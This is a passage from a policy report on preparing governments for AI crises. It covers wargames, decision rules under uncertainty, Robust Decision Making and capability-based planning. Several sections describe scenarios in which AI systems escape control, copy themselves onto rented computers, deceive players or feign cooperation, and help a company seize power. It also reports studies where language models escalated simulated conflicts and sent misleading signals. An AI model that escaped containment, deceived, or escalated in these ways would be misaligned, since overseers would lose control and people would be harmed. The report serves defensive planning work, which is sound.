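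The second turn of Robot Insurgency is written in advance, so repeating the exercise would not show which policy is best. Whatever the players recommend in the first turn, the AI agents have spread around the world by the second. A group that ordered an early shutdown of data centres never learns whether it would have worked. Players concluded that it might be nearly impossible to respond to a rogue AI, but they based this on how far the AI had already spread in the scenario.

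Smith and colleagues are fairly careful about what they conclude. They plan to judge which policies are best only after running a scenario enough times to see trends, and they present their list of capabilities as the ones players raised, not as a complete list. They also propose running the scenario again with players who can trace the attack quickly, or whose infrastructure is better protected. That would be closer to an experiment, especially if RAND assigned players to the two versions at random and had outsiders score the decisions without knowing which version each group had played. Even then, the scores would reflect the outsiders' own beliefs about what works.

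An exercise helps only if people act on the results. In October 2016, British officials rehearsed a severe flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus, and its report concluded that the country's plans could not cope with one. When COVID-19 arrived more than three years later, the government had completed fewer than half of the report's 22 recommendations. An exercise should therefore end with a named person responsible for fixing each gap and a date for checking that they have done so.

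### Exercises with live opponents

In other games, people also play the opponents. In Intelligence Rising, teams represent governments and AI companies. Over several turns, they invest in research, make and break agreements, and try to get ahead of each other, while facilitators decide the results. For *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew lessons from 43 games over four years by asking three facilitators what they had seen.

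The facilitators reported that AI races were destabilising and that avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to keep them robust. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game. RAND's single committee can't produce findings like these because there are no other players to make agreements with it or break them.

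The evidence from the 43 games is what three people remember and consider typical. Facilitators are more likely to remember a dramatic betrayal than an agreement that held. Recording every game in a standard form and having several people code the results would help with this. Facilitators also decide the consequences of players' actions. If they believe that races are dangerous, they will tend to rule that a team that skimps on safety has an accident, and players will learn that races are dangerous. To counter this bias, the organisers could give some games to facilitators who think alignment is easy.

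The AI Futures Project also has a role-play exercise, in which players take the parts of governments, company leaders and the AI systems themselves. Because a person plays the AI, it can deceive the other players, which is hard to reproduce in a written briefing. Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on such wargames for *AI 2027*, and the AI Futures Project used tabletop exercises again for *Plan A*. The writers learned of moves in these games that they might not have thought of themselves. But if a race ends badly in both a game and a scenario, the two results are not independent evidence, because the same group wrote the game's rules and the scenario.

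An opponent with real freedom can also embarrass the organisers. In Millennium Challenge 2002, a $250 million American military exercise, the retired general Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy and sank much of the American fleet in a surprise attack. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what Van Riper could do next. They had some reason to, since thousands of troops were waiting to practise the later stages, but an exercise stops testing the plan when its organisers overrule the most successful attacker.

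At the other extreme, the Canadian government's exercise was closer to a scenario-planning workshop than to a game. On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, brought about 30 people together in Ottawa for a day. They included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the industry. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, describe five futures for 2030 that the workshop considered:

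- AI progress stalls at about today's level.
- AI becomes much more capable, though still short of AGI, and people depend on it too much.
- Two or more companies or governments each control a superintelligence.
- One company or government controls the only superintelligence.
- Nobody controls the superintelligence.

The main conclusion was that governments must prepare for the full range of futures, including superintelligence within five years. This conclusion was almost unavoidable because three of the five futures contain superintelligence and the organisers had picked futures that show neglected risks. Participants received a background paper beforehand, and the final report combines their discussion with that paper and other literature, so readers can't easily tell what the day changed.

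The Canadian report challenges one of RAND's premises. RAND's exercises start once something has gone wrong, on the theory that crises will drive policy. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think that once an uncontrolled superintelligence exists and can outthink people, it is most likely too late to stop it. They put prevention first, but also recommend emergency plans as a last resort, including shutting down the internet and keeping paper or other non-digital backups. Both could be right about different dangers. A day-after exercise is useful for a cyberattack that a country can survive, but much less useful for a disaster it could not recover from. For such a disaster, the most valuable part of RAND's format is the optional step in which players work backwards.

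| Exercise | Players | Who plays the opponent? |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's Day After AGI series | 10–16 people, usually as one committee | Nobody; the second turn is fixed |
| Intelligence Rising | Teams as governments and AI companies | Other teams |
| AI Futures Project | Individuals as governments, companies and AI | Other players, including the AI |
| Canadian workshop | About 30 people discussing five futures | Nobody |

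### Language models as players

A language model can play through the same crisis a thousand times, with one detail changed each time, for less than it costs to bring a dozen officials together. That would solve the problem of having too few runs, provided the model makes the same decisions people would.

The most direct test is *Human vs. Machine* (2024), in which Max Lamparth and colleagues put 214 national security experts through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then had language models play it. The models' decisions broadly resembled the experts' but differed significantly on individual actions, and the models could be more aggressive. The results also depended on which model the researchers used and on whether it decided for a team directly or first wrote out a discussion between the players. Those discussions were poor and showed what Lamparth and colleagues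 call a "farcical harmony".

The researchers also told the models what kind of people the players were, but this made no significant difference, even when they described everyone as a pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath. This is a serious limitation for AI crises because in Two Moonshots, what players recommended depended on what they feared most. A simulation that can't represent such differences would miss the main finding.

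Other studies have looked for escalation without a human comparison group. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models run simulated worlds of eight countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they launched nuclear weapons. In early 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London set newer models, including GPT-5.2, against each other in simulated nuclear crises. The models sent misleading signals and reasoned about what their opponent believed. None backed down completely, even under acute pressure, and the taboo on using nuclear weapons did little to restrain them.

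The newer models were clearly more skilful players, but they might have become better at winning without becoming more like human experts. Developers have since released much stronger models, and researchers would have to repeat Lamparth's comparison with those before using them to predict what a government would do.

Governments may not wait for that. In an exercise for *Red Kraken*, a July 2026 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, American legislators played their own government and an AI agent played Beijing. CSIS wants the executive branch to run more of these exercises, varying conditions such as the amount of warning and how far private companies cooperate. An AI opponent makes it easy to try many versions. But legislators may mistake what one model writes about Beijing for evidence of how Beijing behaves. It is safer to use the agent to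 come up with attacks nobody had considered, then ask specialists on China which are plausible.

A language model may be better suited than any person to play one part, the rogue agents. In Robot Insurgency, these agents never react to the players because the scenario fixes everything in advance. A model could respond to each shutdown attempt and find routes the players had left open, inside a simulated network with no connection to real systems. Developers train their models to cooperate with people, so facilitators would need to watch for a model that plays the part too politely. An easy win could leave officials overconfident.

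## Comparing strategies when probabilities are disputed

Scenarios and exercises usually leave planners with several strategies, each of which does well in some futures and badly in others. If the planners agreed on how likely each future was, they could weight each strategy's scores by those probabilities and choose the strategy with the highest total. Under deep uncertainty they don't agree, so they need either another way to choose or a way to find out which of their disagreements affect the choice.

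The table below uses invented scores. A government can put most of its effort into alignment research, negotiating an international slowdown, or preparing for AI crises. AI progress may be slow or fast, and the leading countries may or may not cooperate. Higher scores are better, and they can exceed 100.

| Strategy | Slow, cooperation | Slow, no cooperation | Fast, cooperation | Fast, no cooperation |
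|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research only | 100 | 90 | 60 | 10 |
| Negotiated slowdown | 80 | 70 | 80 | 20 |
| Crisis preparation | 50 | 50 | 50 | 40 |

Research does best in both slow futures, where researchers have time to finish. The slowdown does best when progress is fast but countries are willing to agree on limits. Crisis preparation does best when progress is fast and nobody cooperates, because the government can then do little except limit the damage.

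### Four decision rules

In the formulas below, s(a, f) is the score of strategy a in future f, and p(f) is the weight a planner gives that future. The weights add up to 1.

| Rule | Formula | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average (expected value) | Choose the a with the largest Σ p(f) × s(a, f) | With equal weights, research (65, against 62.5 for the slowdown and 47.5 for preparation) |
| Best worst case (maximin) | Choose the a whose lowest s(a, f) is largest | Preparation (40, against 20 for the slowdown and 10 for research) |
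| Smallest maximum regret | Regret is the best score in f minus s(a, f); choose the a whose largest regret is smallest | The slowdown (20, against 30 for research and 50 for preparation) |
| Most passes (satisficing) | Choose the a with s(a, f) ≥ t in the most futures, where t is the pass mark | The slowdown if t is 70 (three futures); preparation if t is 40 (all four) |

*Highest average* depends on the weights, and even equal weights depend on how the planners divide up the futures. Suppose they split "fast, no cooperation" into a war, a campaign of sabotage and a quiet race, and each strategy scores the same in all three as it did before. There are now six futures, and the slowdown beats research by 48.3 to 46.7, although nobody has learned anything new. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their library of AI crises. Their choice of which scenarios to include acts as a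 set of weights even if they don't assign any, and assigning them would bring them back to predicting how likely each scenario is.

The *best worst case* rule compares strategies only by their lowest scores. It picks crisis preparation, which beats the slowdown by 20 points in one future but loses by 20 or 30 in each of the others. It would still pick crisis preparation if everyone thought that one future had a one-in-a-million chance. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine climate and economics, finds that the rule's choices are often too conservative.

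Under *smallest maximum regret*, adding a strategy that loses can change which strategy wins. Suppose an official adds full-speed development, which scores 115, 60, 30 and 0. Its largest regret is 50, so it doesn't win. But its 115 raises the best score in the slow, cooperative future, which increases the slowdown's largest regret from 20 to 35. Research's largest regret is still 30, so research now wins instead of the slowdown.

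*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) raises another objection, which matters more for catastrophic risk. If runaway warming made the planet uninhabitable, people would call it a catastrophe even if they discovered that nobody could have prevented it. Regret would be zero, because no available strategy would have done better. In the invented table, preparation has no regret in the fast, uncooperative future, but its score of 40 could still represent a disaster.

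The winner under *Most passes* depends on the pass mark. The slowdown wins at 70 only because it scores exactly 70 in one future. At 71 it ties with research, and at 90 research wins. The rule also counts a near miss and a disaster as the same failure, so research would fail in the last future whether it scored 10 or 69.

A compromise rule named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz takes a weighted average of each strategy's best and worst scores. An optimist puts more weight on the best score, and a pessimist puts more on the worst. Research comes first if the weight on the best score is above 37.5%, and preparation comes first if it is below that. The slowdown cannot come first at any weight, because the rule ignores its main advantage, which is that it does fairly well in most futures. Mogensen and Thorstad make a similar complaint about versions of the rule that use only the most optimistic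 and most pessimistic probabilities, because these ignore all the moderate opinions in between.

### Which weights would change the decision?

Planners can make more progress by working out which weights would change their choice. Let w be the weight on fast progress with cooperation, and let the other three futures share the rest equally. Research then averages 60w + 200(1 − w)/3, and the slowdown averages 80w + 170(1 − w)/3. The slowdown has the higher average when 20w > 10(1 − w), that is, when w is above one third.

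The same calculation for fast progress without cooperation gives two turning points. Research has the highest average if the probability of that future is below 40%, the slowdown if it is between 40% and about 57%, and preparation if it is higher. Two officials who put the probability at 10% and 35% don't need to resolve their disagreement, because both should choose research. Officials who put it at 35% and 60% would choose differently, so it may be worth paying for better evidence.

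This still requires judgement, because somebody has to supply the scores. If research scored 80 instead of 100 in the slow, cooperative future, it would fall behind the slowdown even with equal weights. A real government would have to get the scores from expert opinion or a model.

### Robust Decision Making, step by step

RAND's Robust Decision Making (RDM) method tests strategies against thousands of computed futures instead of a few futures with guessed scores. It relies on *exploratory modelling*, Steven Bankes's idea of running a model under many assumptions without treating any single run as a forecast.

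The rule on testing AI models before release can serve as a small example, again with invented numbers. Suppose companies are allowed to release a model untested if no government team is free to test it.

1. *List the uncertainties, actions, relationships and measures.* The government doesn't know how many advanced models companies will release each year (6 to 36), how long one team will need to test a model (one to four months), or what share of dangerous models a test will catch (40% to 95%). Its main action is to hire teams, and it starts with three. The relationship is that the share of dangerous models caught equals the share of models tested times the share that a test catches. The measure is whether the government catches at least 70% of dangerous models before release.
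2. *Simulate thousands of futures.* The computer picks a value for each uncertainty, calculates the result, and repeats this with other values. In one future, companies release 24 models a year, a test takes two months, and tests catch 80% of dangerous models. Three teams can do 18 tests a year. They therefore test 75% of the models and catch 60% of the dangerous ones, so the rule fails.
3. *Find where the strategy fails.* Here it fails when there are too many models for the teams, when tests miss too much, or through a combination of the two.
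4. *Revise it.* A fourth team would raise the number of tests to 24 and the share caught to 80%, which fixes the future in step 2. But no number of teams can help if a test catches only 60% of dangerous models. For those futures the government needs something else, such as monitoring models after release.
5. *Repeat.* The analysts run the revised strategy through the futures again and look for new failures. They also look for futures that they left out the first time.

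At some point the remaining failures cost too much to fix. If companies released 36 models a year and each test took four months, the government would need 12 teams to test them all, four times the original staff. Officials have to decide whether covering that extreme is worth paying for. According to Mogensen and Thorstad, RDM's developers say that it reduces a complicated problem to a few important trade-offs for decision-makers to consider, rather than picking the best strategy.

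The fifth step also lets people question the model. Someone might point out that if the government makes companies wait for a test before releasing their AI models, the companies may use them internally for longer. The original model leaves out this relationship, so the analysts would have to add it as well as a new action.

Thorstad's *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* uses London's flood defences as an example of a problem that suits the method. A wall along the Thames that is too low could let the city flood before 2100, and one that is too high would waste taxpayers' money, but climate models don't give reliable local predictions that far ahead. Analysts could test different heights against a range of water levels and patterns of building, then use the failures to design new wall layouts.

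### Scenario discovery

After thousands of runs, analysts may have a long list of failures they can't interpret. *Scenario discovery* uses a search algorithm to find a simple description of the conditions under which a strategy tends to fail, and that description becomes a scenario. Analysts therefore use test results to choose the important uncertainties, whereas planners using the two-axis method choose them before testing anything.

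Suppose analysts simulate a negotiated slowdown in 1,000 futures, and it fails in 200. The algorithm finds a region in which AI speeds up research at least fourfold and inspections take more than two years to set up. The region contains 180 futures, and the slowdown fails in 150 of them. Two measures show how well this region describes the failures:

- *Coverage* is the share of all failures that fall inside the region: 150 ÷ 200, or 75%.
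- *Density* is the share of futures inside the region that are failures: 150 ÷ 180, or about 83%.

Outside the region, the slowdown fails in only 50 of 820 futures, or about 6%. The two conditions therefore explain most of the failures, though a planner should still check whether the other 50 have a different cause.

A common algorithm, the Patient Rule Induction Method, starts with all 1,000 futures, where density is only 20%. At each step, it trims a thin slice from one edge, such as the futures in which inspections begin soonest, selecting the slice whose removal raises density most. Coverage falls whenever a trimmed slice contains failures, so the analysts must decide when to stop. Stopping at 320 futures with 190 failures would give 95% coverage but only 59% density. Continuing to 100 futures with 95 failures would raise density to 95% but reduce coverage to about 48%.

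The region also has to be simple enough to use. Defining it by seven conditions might improve both percentages, but officials would struggle to remember them all or notice when they were coming true.

The computer sampled futures to cover the possibilities, not to match their likelihood, so a density of 83% does not mean that the slowdown has an 83% chance of failing if the two conditions hold. The results also do not show how likely the two conditions are to hold, so planners still have to ask experts that one question.

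Helgeson points out a drawback of such simplicity. In his Boston reservoir example, experts need only judge whether the climate will be too dry for the existing system. But "too dry" includes both slight and severe shortages, so officials can't attach a single cost to it. A region that describes one strategy's failures may also not describe another's well, and analysts have to repeat the search whenever they substantially change the strategy.

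### A study of carbon taxes and subsidies

Mogensen and Thorstad describe an early RDM study, published in 2000, in which David Robalino and Robert Lempert examined whether a government that taxes carbon emissions should also subsidise energy-efficient technology. Robalino and Lempert compared a tax alone, subsidies alone, and both together.

Robalino and Lempert built an *agent-based model*, which simulates many individual decision-makers instead of assuming everyone behaves like an average person. The model's energy users chose what to consume. Their choices affected the economy and government policy, which affected their later choices.

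They knew some inputs quite precisely, such as the concentration of carbon dioxide before industrialisation, about 280 parts per million. They could give only a range for others. For example, they assumed that a 10% change in energy costs would change economic growth by between 0% and 1% of its value.

There were too many combinations to run them all, so a search algorithm chose 1,611 to represent the rest. The researchers then identified the five inputs that mattered most to the decision, varied those across the 1,611 combinations, and held the others at their average values. For each future they calculated every policy's regret, which is how far it fell short of the best of the three policies.

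Combining the tax with subsidies could do better than the tax alone if energy users had different preferences and either energy technologies became more worthwhile as their use grew or people learned about them by trying them. Otherwise, the case for adding subsidies was weaker.

Robalino and Lempert introduced probabilities only after this. They mapped which policy was preferable as they varied the chance that climate damage would be high and the chance that the economy would depart from standard assumptions about learning and scale. The combination was preferable when both chances were moderate or large. People who disagreed about whether the chances were moderate or large could therefore support the same policy.

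An RDM analysis ends by searching the full range of possibilities for counterexamples, because holding most inputs at their averages could hide a failure that occurs only when one of them is extreme.

The study shows what a policy's success would depend on if the model is roughly right, but not whether governments that use RDM make better decisions. Mogensen and Thorstad note that studies of RDM's success have looked at how decision-makers use and perceive it, because the long-term results of their decisions are not yet known.

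### Proposals to simulate AI policy

Several researchers want to use these methods for AI. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) calls simulation one of the most underused tools in AI governance and recommends testing rules in simulations before introducing them, mainly to discover side effects and how people might adapt. Mengesha and colleagues have applied some of RDM's principles to government crisis capabilities, but they used their own ratings rather than simulations.

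As of December 2026, no published study appears to take an AI governance strategy through the full procedure, from simulating thousands of futures to revising the strategy. Some existing models could supply parts of such a study. The AI Futures Project's forecasting models simulate how quickly AI might automate research. Epoch AI's GATE, released in 2025, simulates how investment in computing, automation and economic growth affect each other. These models are mainly for exploring how AI might develop, whereas an RDM study would also have to include the strategies of governments and companies and find where each one fails.

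Such a study might use an agent-based model in which companies decide how much to spend on safety, governments decide what to inspect, and each reacts to the others. An algorithm could then search for good combinations of policies, such as a particular computing limit and number of inspectors. It would keep the combinations for which any improvement on one measure would worsen another. Officials could then see, for example, how much economic benefit they would have to give up to lower the risk of losing control. The analysts would then test these combinations in tens of thousands of other futures, because a combination that suits the futures used to design it may do badly in others.

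A single team could make this affordable by building an open model that many think tanks could adapt. But organisations that used the same model would share its errors. At the moment, if one think tank overlooks a way that a treaty could fail, another may notice it. That would be less likely if they had all tested their plans on the same model.

### The lack of a trusted model

Thorstad thinks RDM can apply to a wide range of problems, provided people understand them well enough to model them and calculate how different options would perform. It is doubtful whether AI development meets that condition.

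A water planner knows that a reservoir's level depends on what flows in and out, even without knowing how much rain will fall in 2060, and can check a model against decades of records. An AI planner doesn't know the equivalent relationships. Nobody can say how much a given amount of alignment research lowers the chance of losing control, or whether a pause in one country would slow its rivals or encourage them. As with forecasts of catastrophe, there are no past cases to check a model against.

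Even models of AI progress, which draw on more data, have missed important developments. For example, the AI Futures Project's models assigned a very low probability to the recent speed-up at Anthropic. A policy simulation that used those models would have included very few futures with such a speed-up.

Different assumptions can also reverse the advice. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a simple model of an AI race in which teams cut back on safety to go faster. They found that the danger can increase when teams know more about each other's capabilities. *Plan A*'s requirement that companies publish their research might look reckless in a simulation built on this model, but essential in one that focused on outsiders finding faults in published work. Running either simulation 10,000 times would not show which was more realistic.

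Supporters of exploratory modelling have a partial answer, which is to treat the relationships as uncertain too and run several rival models instead of trusting one. If a strategy fails in every model, planners have good reason to revise it, but they learn less when it succeeds, because the models may all leave out the same thing. For instance, a simulation that gives every AI system a fixed level of safety can't easily represent one that pretends to cooperate.

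Officials may also trust a computer's output too much. Readers of *AI 2027* know they are reading a story, but a chart of 10,000 futures can look like evidence even when its inputs are guesses. Analysts should at least publish their assumptions and show which ones change the result.

Smaller problems whose mechanics people understand are therefore a sensible place to start. Analysts could simulate whether a regulator has enough staff to test every new model, how many chips a country could hide from a given number of inspectors, or how fast officials could switch off a set of data centres. A study of inspections could show that 50 inspectors would miss too much under a treaty, though not whether the treaty would prevent catastrophe.

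### The debate over "good enough"

RDM researchers often recommend *robust satisficing*, choosing the strategy that gives a good-enough result across the widest range of futures. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, defend it as a standard for rational choice. They think people who try to get the best possible outcome when uncertainty is severe enough may be deceiving themselves about what they can calculate.

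The philosopher John Broome accepts that the evidence on climate policy doesn't settle the probabilities, but he would still make a best guess and choose the policy with the highest expected value. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that the best policy under one guess might be catastrophic under another that the evidence doesn't rule out. It seems unwise to let the choice of policy depend on the guess someone happened to make.

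**Relation to expected value.** To find the strategy that passes in the "widest range" of futures, planners need some way to measure a range. If they count each future equally, they are treating all futures as equally likely. In the invented table, with a pass mark of 70, the slowdown passes in three of the four futures. It also has the highest expected value, 0.75, if each pass is worth 1, each failure is worth 0 and the futures have equal weights. Jonathan Rosenhead, Martin Elton and Shiv Gupta acknowledged this equivalence in 1972 for their own measure of robustness. The equivalence is awkward for people who reject expected value because they don't believe in the probabilities.

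Planners can try to avoid the problem by counting how many reasonable sets of probabilities, rather than how many futures, make a strategy look good enough. But if they treat those sets as equally likely to be right, they still end up with a single set of probabilities. For example, someone who thinks the true chance of fast progress is equally likely to be 20% or 60% should act as if it is 40%. The statistician Leonard Savage made this argument against putting probabilities on probabilities.

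Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a reply to the critics. The evidence may support only a vague opinion, so that no estimate in the set is the right one. The share of estimates that favour a strategy is then not the probability that anything is true. They are unsure how many people this will persuade, partly because RDM researchers often describe probabilities as "unknown", which implies that a correct one exists. They also accept that the reply fails if the rule counts futures directly, since exactly one future will happen. The usual version of the rule does count futures, so the critics seem to be right about it.

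Caring about robustness doesn't by itself explain why RDM looks for a "good enough" strategy, since a planner who cares about robustness could still choose the strategy that is best in the widest range of cases. Herbert Simon, who introduced the idea of satisficing, had in mind people who save effort by searching through options one at a time and stopping at the first acceptable one. That reason doesn't carry over well to RDM, which compares all the listed options side by side.

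Mogensen and Thorstad offer a reason based on voting, treating each reasonable set of probabilities as a voter. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a tax combined with a subsidy, and 40% prefer a tax alone. If each voter supports only one option, the combination wins. But if someone divides the combination into two versions, one with a more generous subsidy, each version may get 30%, and the tax alone wins with 40%. Planners can divide almost any policy this way, so the result would depend on how they listed the options.

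The problem disappears if voters can support every option they find good enough, because most supporters of one combination would also accept the other. But this works only if the pass mark is fixed. If "good enough" means "close to the best option available", as it does when RDM researchers measure regret, a new option can still change the winner. Mogensen and Thorstad admit that voting systems with no pass mark might do better.

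**Does it protect against a bad model?** Another defence of robust satisficing is that, even if it involves hidden probabilities, it gives better results when a model is too simple. A strategy can have the highest score partly because the model overestimates it. Suppose ten strategies are all worth 50 points, and the model's estimate of each is typically off by about 10. On average, the top-scoring strategy will score about 65, which is 15 points more than it is worth. This resembles *overfitting* in statistics, where a curve fits the available data so closely that it predicts new data badly.

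Mogensen and Thorstad come close to making this argument. They note that simple rules which ignore some information can be more accurate than complicated ones. They also think it can make sense to aim for a satisfactory result in a model even if people want the greatest welfare, because the model may not fully capture the problem.

The invented table shows how this might help. If the model gives research a score of 100 in the slow, cooperative future when the true score is 80, correcting the error lowers research's average from 65 to 60, and it loses to the slowdown. With a pass mark of 70, the error makes no difference because research passes either way. But if the slowdown's score of 70 should be 69, it loses a pass and its lead. Robust satisficing therefore protects planners from errors in scores far from the pass mark, but even a small error can matter when a score is close to it. Planners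 should move the mark up and down a little to see whether the winner changes.

Planners can use RDM without rejecting expected value. Thorstad argues that RDM is best understood as a heuristic, a practical procedure for making decisions, rather than a new theory of what makes a decision right. Planners who use it leave out some information to concentrate on what matters most, and they pay close attention to how they find options and revise their models. He thinks this approach suits institutions, which can carry out long analyses, have to decide as a group and must explain their decisions afterwards. Someone who believes that the right choice is always the one with the highest expected value could still use RDM if it found such choices more reliably than a direct calculation.

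Researchers could test experimentally whether it does, without waiting decades for an answer. They could build a complicated simulation to stand in for the real world, give several teams simplified versions with different errors, and have each team choose one strategy under each rule. Running those strategies in the full simulation would show which rule led to the smallest losses.

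## Choosing which government capabilities to build

In capability-based planning, officials ask what a government would need to be able to do in many different crises, so they don't have to predict which crisis is most likely. (A capability here is something a government can do, not something an AI model can do.) For example, a government might need to reach every large cloud-computing company within an hour, whether an AI model had escaped onto rented computers or criminals were using those computers to attack hospitals.

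### Origins in defence

American defence planners used to design forces around one enemy and one detailed war. In *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* (2002), Paul Davis of RAND describes the alternative as planning for a wide range of challenges within a budget that forces choices. According to the National Academies' *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005), the main fault of the older approach was that it relied on single scenarios, not that it considered threats. Capability planners therefore still write scenarios, but they use many.

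One of Davis's examples is the ability to halt an invasion within 100 km. An army that meets little resistance on the ground can advance 40 to 100 km a day, so the defenders have one to two and a half days to stop it. They need a working headquarters and good surveillance almost immediately, and the Pentagon can measure how long these take to set up after a warning. Davis does not specify how to deal with the enemy's air defences, since stealth aircraft or long-range missiles might work as well as attacking them directly. A government could set a similar goal for AI, such as cutting a rogue model off from its computers within an hour, and compare legal powers, contracts and technical switches as ways to achieve it.

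Davis also uses invented figures to compare purchases. A package of small bombs raises the forces' overall score from 5 to 6.2 out of 10 for $50 million. A large package of communications and surveillance equipment raises it from 5 to 7 but costs $2 billion. The bombs add 24 points per billion dollars and the equipment adds 1, so a planner with little money would buy the bombs first. The scores depend on how leaders weigh goals such as reassuring allies and winning wars, and Davis thinks no formula can make that judgement for them.

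The Pentagon later approved new weapons through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS). The system drew frequent criticism, and in August 2025 Pentagon leaders ordered its closure after 22 years (*Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). Official slides on its replacement, *The Joint Force Requirements Process (JFRP)*, describe the old system as document-heavy. The new process starts from a ranked list of military problems, which is close to Davis's original advice that leaders concentrate on a few difficult missions.

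### Homeland security's list

After the attacks of September 2001, American officials applied the method to civil emergencies. They listed nearly 4,800 tasks that the 15 National Planning Scenarios might require, then worked out which capabilities those tasks called for. The Department of Homeland Security's *Target Capabilities List* (2007) contains 37 capabilities, with ways to measure many of them. For example, when a disaster comes with advance warning, everyone affected should be out within 72 hours of the evacuation order.

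The scenarios' emphasis on terrorism carried over into training. *The National Preparedness System* (Bea 2005), a report for Congress, notes that some federal grants paid only for exercises that involved terrorism. Although one of the scenarios was a major cyberattack, none of the 37 capability titles mentions computers. The list has since evolved into 32 "core capabilities", according to FEMA's *Core Capability Development Sheets* (2020).

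American policy may be moving back towards ranking risks. A March 2025 executive order, quoted in Route Fifty's *Trump order put states at the forefront of cyber and natural disaster* (2025), calls for a review that would shift critical infrastructure policy from an all-hazards approach to a "risk-informed" one. If officials take that to mean preparing for the most likely threats, they could give unfamiliar AI crises lower priority.

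### A pilot for AI crises

Mengesha and colleagues applied capability-based planning to AI in a pilot published in August 2026, which they call a proof of concept. They chose the four classes of AI threat they considered most severe and picked three axes for each, with two values per axis.

| Threat class | First axis | Second axis | Third axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Few or many hold the AI | Tangible or intangible harm | AI has or hasn't begun to improve itself repeatedly |
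| Concentration of power | Someone does or doesn't intend the outcome | The user is or isn't authorised | AI acts alone or a person approves |
| AI and biology | Intended or not | Authorised or not | Few or many hold the AI |
| AI and cyberattacks | Intended or not | Few or many hold the AI | AI acts alone or a person approves |

The four classes together have 32 combinations. The library has 28 scenarios, so some combinations have no scenario. Working through the combinations makes planners consider crises they might otherwise miss, such as an accidental biological disaster that began with a scientist who was authorized to use the AI.

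The team listed 65 capabilities, each written as a function applied to a target. "Immediate containment", for example, can apply to computing power, models, their deployment or infrastructure. It makes sense to treat these separately because switching off a data centre requires different people and legal powers from withdrawing a model from customers.

Raters then judge a capability against a scenario on five criteria:

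- *Applicability*: does the scenario create a need for it? If not, the raters leave the rest blank.
- *Effectiveness*: how much would it change the outcome, from negligible to major?
- *Necessity*: would the response fail without it, with no realistic substitute?
- *Side effects*: how much harm would using it do? The lowest rating covers only money and effort. The highest covers harm that lasts for years or falls on people who were in little danger from the crisis.
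- *Deployability*: could a competent government put it together during the crisis, without having prepared?

The answers depend on when the government acts, so the raters go through the story in order. They look for the first moment when the need exists, a well-meaning government would know about it and agree to act, and the action could reach its target. They rate effectiveness, necessity and side effects at that moment. For deployability, they give the government until further delay would make the capability less effective or more harmful.

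The assumption that the government means well fits poorly with the risk of concentration of power, because the government may be the one causing it. An emergency power to switch off computers, for example, could also help a president silence opponents.

### Counting the scenarios

The ratings feed into decision rules, as scores did in the comparison of strategies. For a given capability and scenario, five variables each equal 1 if a condition holds and 0 otherwise: A if the capability is applicable, N if it is necessary, D if the government could deploy it without preparation, E if it is at least partly effective, and X if its side effects are no worse than "significant", the level below "severe".

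The no-regret rule looks for capabilities that help in many scenarios without doing too much harm:

No-regret count = Σ (A × E × X)

An insurance rule favours capabilities that a government could neither do without nor improvise. With the same ratings, planners can write it as:

Insurance count = Σ (A × E × N × (1 − D))

Both sums run over all the scenarios. Suppose the capability is an emergency cut-off, which lets officials make cloud companies switch off particular computers. The scenarios and ratings below are invented.

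| Scenario | Applicable | Effectiveness | Necessary | Side effects | Deployable unprepared | No-regret | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model copies itself onto rented computers | Yes | Major | Yes | Significant | No | 1 | 1 |
| Criminals run hacking agents on a few rented computers | Yes | Partial | No | Low | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Terrorists release a virus they designed months ago on a laptop | No | – | – | – | – | 0 | 0 |
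| A company uses its AI to seize control of ministries, on computers that hospitals share | Yes | Major | No | Severe | No | 0 | 0 |

The cut-off has a no-regret count of 2 out of 4 and an insurance count of 1 out of 4. In the second scenario, cloud companies would probably cooperate without a special power, so the government has less reason to prepare one. In the fourth, switching off the hospitals' computers would do severe harm, and the police could arrest the company's managers instead.

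### Coordination came out ahead

Coordination capabilities did best under most of the pilot's rules. Mengesha and colleagues therefore recommend two cheap steps: naming a lead institution for each class of crisis, and checking which working relationships the government already has with AI companies, their suppliers and allied regulators. They cite Chatham House research showing that officials built such networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19 instead of beforehand. They could not find an organisation in Britain responsible for working out which AI capabilities are needed across departments.

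A rating convention may have raised coordination's ranking. To judge each capability on its own, raters assume that everything it depends on is missing and that everything that follows it works. This probably favours capabilities that come early in a response over those that come late, such as containment. But the two steps cost so little that the case for them doesn't depend much on the ranking.

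The pilot also found that 12 of the 13 capabilities it rated needed at least some advance preparation. The gap between what the scenarios required and what an unprepared government could put together was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power. It was only 38% for biology and 36% for cyberattacks, where health and security agencies can already do some of the work.

Nine of the 13 capabilities passed the no-regret test in at least one scenario that was globally catastrophic but did not threaten humanity's survival. The other four were all forms of containment, and were needed only in the scenarios that did threaten survival. So an official who dismisses the idea of human extinction could still support most of the capabilities, but containment would be harder to fund. In the Robot Insurgency exercise, players wanted containment capabilities but didn't know whether the government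 had any.

These results rest on a small number of judgements. The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities against the 28 scenarios, which covers 364 of 1,820 capability-scenario pairs, or 20%, and rated each capability at most twice. Rating the other 52 could change the ranking. The effectiveness of something no government has tried is a guess, so the difference between 62% and 57% means little. The larger difference between those two classes and the other two is more believable.

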